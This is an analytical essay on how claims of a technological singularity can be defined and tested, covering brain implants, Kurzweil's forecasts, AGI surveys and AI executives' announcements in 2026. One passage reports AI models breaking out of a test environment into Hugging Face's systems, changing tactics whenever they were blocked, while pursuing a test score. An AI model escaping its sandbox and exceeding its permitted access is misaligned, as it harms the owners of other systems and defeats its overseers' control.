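The optional form is easier to test because it concerns a product. Here is one possible version.

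| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Any healthy adult, in at least one country where the sale is legal |
| Price | At most $50,000 in 2026 money, including surgery |
| Risk | Fewer than 1 buyer in 100 suffers a serious complication within a year |
| Benefit | At least 15 points more on a test of new reasoning problems, on a scale where the standard deviation among the comparison group is 15 |
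| Comparison | People who use the same AI through a screen and keyboard |

The most important comparison is between people who use an AI through an implant and people who use the same AI on a laptop. Suppose that people score 100 unaided, 140 with the laptop and 142 with the implant. A company could advertise a gain of 42 points, but the implant added only 2. The problems also have to be hard enough that people with laptops don't get full marks, as Vinge's remark about the workstation implies.

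The trial of the benefit could be small, since about 16 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points. Showing that surgery is safe takes many more people. If none of *n* people has a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take around 300 buyers with no complications. Neuralink claimed in January 2026 that its 21 participants had suffered no serious problems due to the device. Even if that is right, the true rate of such problems could be as high as 13%.

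### Brain implants in 2026

The brain-computer interfaces that most people call brain implants record the activity of nerve cells while the user tries or imagines a movement, and software translates the pattern into letters or cursor movements. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a large trial of the kind that can support a request to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then, and that the implant remains experimental. In July 2024, Musk forecast about a thousand recipients by 2026, according to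 Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game in which the user clicks on the marked square in a grid. With *N* squares, the score in bits per second is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds.

One correct click a second on a grid of 900 squares amounts to 9.8 bits a second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a running record of the company's announcements, puts an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants reached that range, and one, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, who is paralysed, had reached 9.51 with only 15% of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. His result suggests that the number of electrodes isn't what limits cursor control, which weakens the case for expecting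 a great leap from millions of channels.

Typing speed is the other common measure. In March 2026, the BrainGate research group published results from two people who typed by trying to move their fingers, while a language model helped predict the letters. The faster one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* identifies this participant as the one with a spinal cord injury, who could still speak. The other, who has ALS and can't speak, typed about 47 characters a minute at about 81% accuracy, according to Particle.news' *BrainGate Implant Lets Two People With Paralysis Type at Near-Texting Speeds*.

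Implants that decode attempted speech can be faster. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman with ALS communicated at 62 words a minute, but the software got almost a quarter of the words wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported an error rate of 2.5% for a man with ALS who talked at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes as conversational speed.

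To compare text with clicks, the next table uses five characters per word and one bit per character, a common estimate for English that accounts for how predictable text is. The table does not deduct anything for errors.

| Method | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, typing (2026) | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Card and colleagues, speech (2024) | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
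| Neuralink, typing (2026) | up to 40 | not given | 3.3 |
| Willett and colleagues, speech (2023) | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | – | 11.7 |
| Fast typist with a keyboard | 120 | – | 10 |

All these participants were paralysed, and for them the alternative was often far slower or nothing at all. None of the trials tried to make a healthy person think better. None of Neuralink's engineers has an implant, so they can't feel how well the speech software they design works.

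The closest result to a cognitive gain comes from patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of brain activity when each patient remembered well. They found in 2018 that using a patient's own patterns to stimulate the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, improved recall by about 35%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so a healthy adult might gain less or nothing.

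Healthy people have tested interfaces that need no surgery. In a 2025 study at Meta, Jarod Lévy and colleagues had 35 volunteers type sentences while equipment recorded their brain activity. Some wore electrodes on the scalp, and others sat in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The scanner gave better results, and from its recordings alone, software got 32% of the characters wrong on average and 19% for the best volunteers. The volunteers typed on real keyboards, which are much cheaper than the scanner and recorded the same sentences with fewer errors.

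### Is bandwidth the obstacle?

Clubic reports that Musk hopes people will eventually use implants to send information faster than they can speak or type. His case for merging rests on the idea that people think faster than they can communicate. Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks the brain itself is slow, because its basic operations take several million times as long as those of electronic circuits. If he is right, a faster connection to the same brain won't help much.

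The evidence mostly favours Kurzweil on this point. In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of human performance from typing to video games and put the speed of thought at about 10 bits a second. Slow muscles can't explain all of these results. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who solves it blindfolded first memorises the cube in about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second before making any turns. Zheng and Meister predicted that a healthy person with an implant would also communicate at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

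Speech looks faster in some studies. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speakers of all 17 languages they compared convey about 39 bits a second. They counted the information in each syllable given only the syllable before it. Speech carries less new information than that, because listeners also use the rest of the sentence and the topic to predict what comes next. Speech at 150 words a minute carries 12.5 bits a second by the rule of one bit a character. Even if people can think at 39 bits a second, today's cursor implants are within a factor of four of that rate.

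Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims a higher figure for the company's implant, more than 200 bits a second. The benchmark tested how well software could identify the sounds sheep were hearing from recordings of their brains. The result shows how much the device can record, but not how fast a person could communicate through it, because the sheep were only listening.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If a programmer spends 10 minutes of every hour typing and the other 50 reading and thinking, a brain-computer link that made typing instantaneous would make her only 1.2 times as fast. That gain would be useful, but few people would have brain surgery to get it.

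An enthusiast can answer that the figure of 10 bits a second describes thoughts people have finished and chosen to act on. The brain processes much more than that, and a device might pick up a mental picture of a face that a person could never put into words. It might also feed a machine's partial results into the brain, which is closer to what Kurzweil wants. Nobody has shown that either would help anyone think. Vinge warned in 1993 that a fast connection becomes "vastly more intractable" if it has to be added to the paths already in the brain. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, so that a brain could develop around its electrodes.

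### Who takes part

Merger alone is a poor test for the singularity. Machines could surpass people at everything while every human brain stayed as it is. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, didn't require brain implants. Implants could also become as common as glasses and change little else, if they only let a hundred million people type at 40 words a minute, which many people already do with their thumbs. Marcus treats merger as one of several meanings of the singularity and says we're "clearly not there yet". He thinks the kind of interfaces Kurzweil dreams of could take decades or even centuries.

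Defenders can accept all this and reply that whether people take part in the singularity at all depends on merger. Vinge was drawn to intelligence amplification partly because it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance". Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to see how people could keep their collective grasp on the world without technologies such as fusion with machines. Merger also affects how the event looks. Kurzweil wrote that the coming changes would seem to rupture history to people without enhancements.

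This is a good reason to care about merger, but it concerns who would share in the singularity rather than whether it has come. People can also take part without merging, as Alpöge did when he steered Claude towards a promising approach.

Merging might not secure people a role for long, either. Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. Such teams later competed, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Kurzweil expects the biological part of a merged mind to become similarly minor, because it stays the same while the machine part doubles in capability every year. If the two start out equal, the biological part makes up less than a thousandth of the total capability after ten years. Vinge wondered what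 fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so much could have with the person it used to be.

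## How predictions and announcements of the singularity have been scored

Kurzweil's forecasts have dates, so others can check them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Vinge gave a range instead, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

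Vinge was right that the singularity wouldn't come before 2005, and his range ends with 2030. His forecast will be hard to score because he said only that he would be "surprised" by a date outside the range, which isn't a probability. If he meant that the range had a 90% chance, his Brier score will be 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong. If he meant 60%, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.36. The result also depends on which of his wordings is used. Someone who uses the looser 1993 wording and thinks one great theorem is enough could already count the forecast as a success, while someone who uses the stricter 2007 wording has to keep waiting.

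### A billion times all human brains

Kurzweil derived the year 2045 from the price of computing. He put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which gives 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would annually add capacity for 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times that of all human brains.

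The price of computing has fallen far too slowly for a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045. According to Letters from Prometheus, that sum should have bought about 10¹⁶ in 2023, but Kurzweil's own data show about 10¹⁴. Even from 10¹⁶, performance per dollar would have to double every eight months to reach 10²⁶ by 2045. From 10¹⁴, it has to double about 40 times, which takes 80 years at one doubling every two years.

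Letters from Prometheus predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. Even at the highest figure, 10³⁵ calculations per second would cost 10¹⁹ dollars, roughly a hundred thousand times the world's annual economic output, so more spending couldn't reach that total.

Extending an older trend can still produce Kurzweil's total. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that humanity's computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. If growth kept accelerating this way, capacity would reach 10³⁵ by the mid-2040s. But this extrapolates 21 years of data almost four decades further, and the 1960 population forecast failed after a similar extrapolation from a much longer record.

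Reaching Kurzweil's total for computing power wouldn't show that machines had become intelligent, because the world could use all those computers to render films or mine cryptocurrency. Kurzweil thinks the singularity will come from the advances that cheap computing allows in other fields, so his measure is at best a sign that the conditions are right. It has been a poor sign so far. In 2023 hardware was a hundredfold behind his schedule, yet AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, because companies bought far more chips and found better algorithms.

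The factor of a billion is also arbitrary, and Kurzweil doesn't explain why he chose it over a million or a trillion. On his own curve, with a doubling every eight months, a factor of a thousand moves the date by six to seven years, so a million would have given about 2038 and a trillion about 2052. In interviews about his 2024 book, he spoke of expanding human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. That is a different claim from the one about computers, and it gives no unit for measuring intelligence.

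### Who grades the predictions

In his 2010 essay "How My Predictions Are Faring", Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the top two groups as correct gave him a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders with no stake in the result. He took the predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong. Nine people rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people took part.

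| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2010) | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's 9 volunteers (2012–13) | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers (2020) | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The differences between the lists for 2009 can hardly explain a gap of 44 points. Not all the volunteers rated every statement. The earlier exercise produced 531 ratings, or about three per statement, so one harsh or generous person could change the verdict on many of them. The later one produced 3,078, or about 29 per statement, which makes its result much more reliable. People who volunteer to grade Kurzweil may also have strong opinions about him, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

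Much of the disagreement comes from how the predictions are worded. Letters from Prometheus considers them concrete, citing the one that hard drives and other rotating memories "are on their way out". In 2009, most new computers still had a hard drive, but some small laptops used flash memory instead. An honest grader could call the prediction true because the replacement had begun, or false because it had barely begun. Kurzweil also predicted that most purchases of books, music, videos and games would involve no physical object. This is much easier to grade, because "most" means more than half and a grader can count sales.

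Many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that were wrong at the time had come true by 2020. Letters from Prometheus concludes that he usually gets the direction right but is too optimistic about the pace. That may be so, but if we allow him ten extra years, we should allow every forecaster the same, and decide on the allowance before the deadline. We also can't tell whether his 42% success rate is impressive, because nobody asked a group of ordinary engineers in 1999 to predict the same things.

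### A bet with its rules written first

Kurzweil accepted much stricter terms in 2002, when he made a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

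Turing left many details open, so the bettors wrote their own rules:

- Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat on a committee of three or send someone in their place, and together they choose the third member.
- The committee picks three judges and three people who compete with the machine.
- Each judge interviews the machine and all three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
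- The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank has to be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

The bet is still open, and nobody appears to have held a test under these rules. Shorter tests can't settle it, because a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the machine a game or wait for it to forget something. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that they had told to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

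The written rules are enough to decide who has won, but not whether AI has reached human level, which Kurzweil predicted for 2029. Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". A machine could pass by being charming. Even if it was better than the judges at everything they asked about, it could fail because its developers had trained it to admit that it is a machine, or because it knew too much to pass for a person.

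Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes how Marcus offered to bet against this and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't accept the bet. At the same time as his forecast, he predicted that the total computing power of AI would exceed that of all humans within five years. This resembles Kurzweil's measure and has the same weakness, because it depends on an estimate of how much brains compute.

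### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences, has shown how much a predicted date can depend on the question. It asks some researchers, chosen at random, when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. Both questions concern feasibility, whether or not anyone replaces the workers. The table gives the years by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

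| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. One possible explanation for the later date is that the researchers asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made obstacles easier to imagine.

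Reports often quote only one of the 2023 survey's two dates. For example, Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*, a Bulgarian article on Altman's announcement, mentions the survey's 2,778 specialists and the year 2047, but not 2116. The survey predates most of the progress described in earlier sections, so neither date is a good guide to what AI researchers think now.

Metaculus avoids part of the problem by writing down what would count. It has one question about a "weakly general" AI system and another about a "general" one. For each question, a single system has to meet all the conditions.

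| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad multiple-choice exam |
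| Mathematics or programming | Reach the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from written instructions |
| Median forecast | August 2028 | October 2032 |

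The medians are from Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026. The model car requirement probably explains at least part of the four-year gap, because robots are behind software. For the question with the earlier median, AI systems reached the required SAT score years ago, and the language test is no longer hard. But someone still has to run a single system through both the video game and a Turing test modelled on a contest that has closed. That median may therefore reflect how long people will take to hold the tests as well as how long AI will take to pass them.

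The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a date of 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would. Half of that probability falls by the median date, so the typical expert sees about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

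The institute's dates are about two decades later than those on Metaculus, partly because the definitions differ and partly because different people answered. In other cases the definitions nearly match, and the forecasters disagree about when AI will meet them. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward by five months in November 2026, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), it now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, and gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. White-collar work is close to what the institute means by mainly non-physical occupations, so the end of 2027 should provide some evidence about which group to trust, provided they agree on what "able to automate" means.

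The project's co-founder Eli Lifland also wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within three to 12 months". He gave a time frame but no probability, and nothing that happens by November 2027 could show that he was wrong to be worried.

### The announcements of 2026

In 2026, several people who run AI companies went from predicting the singularity to announcing it.

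| Date | Speaker | Words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | It is close, and the climb has begun |
| 22 July | Elon Musk, xAI | "We are in the Singularity" | AI is superhuman at many things |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | A gradual process is under way |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI is starting to speed up science |
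| 22 November | Elon Musk, xAI | "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived" | A machine has outdone all mathematicians |

Hassabis made the most cautious claim. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. His comparison of the present to foothills sets no time limit, so it would be hard to refute even if the singularity were fifty years away.

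Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" helps explain his remark on the podcast *Relentless*. He wrote in the essay that the takeoff had started, and described "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he said was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without people. He also expected daily life to stay recognisable in the 2030s, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. This differs greatly from Ulam's view that human affairs could not go on as before.

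Fortune (2025) quotes the two dated predictions in Altman's essay, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. The 2026 prediction looks correct if we count Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis as a novel insight. The 2027 prediction can't be proved wrong, because "may" also allows for a year without such robots.

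If we rule out what Altman has dated to the future, he seems to mean a period in which AI improves quickly and helps to improve itself. He can't mean that AI does its own research without people, since he expects it to do only a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. He also can't mean that AI surpasses human intelligence in all areas, which Vesti.bg reports he expects by 2030. Fortune (2025) quotes a weaker prediction, that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". Altman is probably right that we are in a period of such improvement, but anyone who said the same when AI first began to write useful code was probably right too.

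Musk has used the word in at least two senses. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he wrote in the summer that AI "is already superhuman at many things". Chess programs and pocket calculators have long been superhuman at some things, so the claim depends on how many things count as "many". His post of 22 November, two days after the announcement of the proof, was a reply to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis by the commentator Liv Boeree. El Cronista (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no evidence. Within hours, LeCun disputed the claim of "undeniable" superintelligence, repeating his objection about driving and robots.

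Clark gave the clearest definition in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok (reprinted in *Import AI 477*; Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as AI drastically speeding up scientific and technical progress until people struggle to keep up. He based this on Vinge's 1993 essay and said that convincing evidence for it had appeared that year, citing achievements in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

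These examples show that AI can contribute to science, but not that science as a whole has sped up. Clark told his audience to expect the overall pace of progress to increase "in the coming years", so he places the effect he defines in the future. He also mentioned a way to check for it. For half a century, most countries have needed more and more researchers to keep up the flow of ideas. If he is right, this trend should reverse, which economists could measure, but his examples don't show that it has.

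Other statements from the autumn were vaguer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* pairs this with a definition from his employer, Mark Zuckerberg, who says superintelligence "surpasses human intelligence in every way". In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil said that humans expand what they are by building thinking machines, and that this will continue exponentially. He gave no date and didn't claim that the singularity he had predicted for 2045 had already happened.

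All of these men profit if people believe them, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make them wrong. Axios treats a shake-up at Google in August as the clearest institutional evidence that the people building AI believe something extraordinary is approaching. Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind to concentrate on AGI, and several leading researchers left to automate research at a start-up. These moves suggest that the people building AI are sincere, but they could still be mistaken. The same article states that the industry has not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement.

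### What the critics checked

Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He therefore tried several definitions himself and found that AI met none of them.

He thinks people are still in control, because they could switch AI off if they wanted to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He also thinks the age of abundance that Musk promises hasn't begun, and that companies wouldn't be quietly rehiring staff if machines could replace them. Merger clearly hasn't happened. He calls the claim "laughable" on Good's definition, since by his count AI can do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He wrote this in the summer, before the Riemann proof, but one more success would bring the total to three at most.

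His check on forecasting is the weakest, because he offers no forecasting record to support his view that we can still see ahead. More importantly, he never tests whether AI is speeding up its own improvement, the criterion for which the executives have the best evidence. He quotes Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but uses it only to ask whether machines surpass people at everything.

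Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam collects their answers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley doesn't believe that the threshold has been reached or that Altman thinks it has, and he points to Altman's own date of March 2028. This is a good argument if "singularity" means that AI has taken over AI research, but it doesn't apply to the looser meaning in "The Gentle Singularity".

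Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Model release dates show why the distinction matters. According to Shivam, the gap between Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. If each gap had kept shrinking to 40% of the last, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the following seven weeks. The gap has instead averaged about 60 days in 2026. A company can also shorten the gap by giving a smaller improvement a new version number.

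Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks AI still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. The Week quotes his comparison of today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Riemer and Peter make the same point in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), which adds that AI can't yet make itself smarter. An employer could easily test for continual learning by giving an AI the same kind of work for a month, with no updates from the developer, and comparing its performance on the last day with its performance on the first.

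James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, was the only one of the group to agree with Altman. He cited an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Barrat took this to show that AI had "slipped from our control".

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over the several days of the break-in, and the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them. But they were trying to get a good score on a test that people had set. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. OpenAI was able to shut these models down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetent security. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found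 three similar cases, according to Hoque in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*.

Even a complete loss of control wouldn't establish that a singularity had come, because a machine can escape human control without surpassing people. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet far beyond what its author intended, and it had no intelligence. Barrat's example is still a good reason to worry about safety.

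Crowcroft conceded more to the executives than Marcus did. He told Live Science that the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI is "certainly a thing slowly arriving", but added that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age.

The table compares the five criteria with the evidence up to late November 2026. Self-improvement has two rows because the result differs between its loose and strict forms.

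| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people at everything | Not met | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful |
| Growth becomes explosive or infinite | Not met | Forecasts put world growth in 2026 at about 3%, a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth |
| AI speeds up its own improvement | Met, with wide margins of error | METR attributes most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI |
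| Self-improvement sustains itself without people | Not met | People still set the goals and check the results, and the published estimates of the feedback are below 1 |
| The future can no longer be forecast | Cannot be judged | Nobody has measured how far ahead people could normally see |
| People merge with machines | Not met | No implant has made a healthy person think better |

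## Combining the criteria into one testable definition

The five criteria don't have to be met at the same time. By late November 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, which met the loose form of one criterion, but the other four had not been met. People can therefore say that the singularity has started if they require only one criterion, or that it is far off if they require all five.

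### Five imagined futures

Each of these futures satisfies at least one criterion.

- Desk work: AI does all desk work better than the best people. That includes AI research, so new models arrive twice as fast as before. Energy, regulation and physical work hold the economy back, and it still grows by 3% a year.
- Copied minds: engineers copy human brains into software, and the copies do paid work. Firms make as many copies as they need, and the economy doubles every month.
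- Implants: half of all adults have a brain implant that makes them slightly better at reasoning than they would be with a laptop.
- Catastrophe: power and communication networks fail around the world, and for four years nobody can forecast prices, elections or harvests more than a few weeks ahead.
- Slow climb: people build slightly better machines every year for fifty years, until the machines are far more intelligent than anyone. Growth stays ordinary, and forecasters see each step coming.

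| Future | Machines surpass people | Explosive growth | AI speeds up its own improvement | Forecasting fails | People merge with machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copied minds | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Implants | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Catastrophe | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Slow climb | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The verdicts on the copied minds are the most debatable. A copy of the best chemist may run faster than the original, but it can only match the original's quality of thought. Rapid economic growth doesn't require self-improvement either. Sandberg reviews a model by Robin Hanson in which machine intelligence makes the economy double within months, although technical progress doesn't speed up as the economy grows faster. The economy grows this quickly partly because firms can manufacture machines to meet demand, while people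 take years to grow up. Real copies would probably speed up research as well, which would add a third "yes".

Forecasting fails in that future because doubling every month is about 280 times today's pace. If everything else sped up as much, someone who can now forecast 21 months ahead could forecast only about two days ahead.

### Four rules

If a singularity requires all five criteria, none of these futures counts. If any one is enough, they all count, including the catastrophe, which has nothing to do with AI. If any two are enough, desk work and copied minds count. If the essential criterion is that machines surpass people, and the others are only symptoms, desk work and the slow climb count. So people can agree on every cell in the table and still disagree about whether each future is a singularity.

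Existing definitions and forecasting questions use all four rules. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to a maths problem, so developers can't succeed by combining four separate programs. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives three descriptions of "transformative AI" and counts anything that fits at least one. The bet between Marcus and Brundage requires success on eight of ten tasks. Vinge treated superhumanity as the essence of the singularity.

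Some definitions of the singularity include conditions that add nothing to a test. Lara and colleagues list three conditions: someone builds an AGI, machines can copy it, and the world finds out about it. They think the second is assured because John von Neumann showed how machines can reproduce themselves, and the third because nobody could keep such a secret. That leaves only the building of an AGI to test.

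A test that makes a singularity easier to claim also makes one harder to rule out. In the statistical test that Jafari and colleagues propose, a claim of runaway growth needs only one stage of development in which the feedback exponent is above 1 and no resource limit prevents runaway growth. To certify that there is no singularity, one must show that the exponent is at most 1 and the resource limits hold at every stage.

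### What the rule does to the probability

Suppose each of the five criteria has a 30% chance of being met by 2045. If they are independent, the chance that all five are met is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The chance that at least one is met is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

The criteria probably aren't independent, since a breakthrough in AI would make several of them more likely. Suppose such a breakthrough has a 25% chance of happening, and each criterion has a 90% chance of being met with the breakthrough and a 10% chance without it. Each criterion still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

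| Rule | Independent | Strongly linked | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.24% | 15% | 30% |
| At least three | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| One essential criterion | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Any one | 83% | 56% | 30% |

The choice of rule for combining the criteria changes the probability of a singularity by a factor of more than 300 if the criteria are independent, but less than four if they are strongly linked. Two people who put that probability at 0.24% and 83% may therefore agree on the chance that each criterion will be met.

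Symptoms are evidence for the essential criterion only if the criteria are linked. In the linked example, one symptom raises the chance that the essential criterion is met from 30% to 70%, and two raise it to 87%. If the criteria were independent, the chance would stay at 30%. Someone who chooses the rule with one essential criterion therefore also has to show that the supposed symptoms tend to accompany that criterion.

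### Eden's three conditions

Eden gives a well-known example of requiring several things at once. He and his colleagues had studied the dispute for years without being able to tell which arguments the critics were attacking, so they organised conference sessions and a book in which critics replied to each essay. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features:

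- Acceleration: some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows faster and faster.
- Discontinuity: history reaches a turning point, which may last hours or decades.
- Superintelligence: minds appear for which measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

The acceleration and discontinuity criteria exclude very little. Some quantity is nearly always accelerating, and the industrial revolution counts as a discontinuity because the turning point may last decades. In Hanson's analysis of world output, which Sandberg also reviews, the economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and about 140 times as fast again with industry. Both changes would meet Eden's definition if it did not also require superintelligence, which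 he concedes nobody can measure satisfactorily.

The conditions also overlap. Eden compares discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, and he thinks the emergence of superintelligence marks such a horizon. If so, superintelligence guarantees discontinuity. The 2013 book's definition didn't mention superintelligence because the editors thought the rest of the text implied it.

Listing the conditions separately still helps show where people disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity, so by Eden's definition he expects superintelligence without a singularity. Chaisson measures complexity by how much energy flows through each kilogram of a system per second, and uses this to compare galaxies, living things and aeroplanes. If this energy flow jumped far above its long-term trend, he would have a reason to reconsider. But Eden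 doesn't specify how large a jump would count as a discontinuity.

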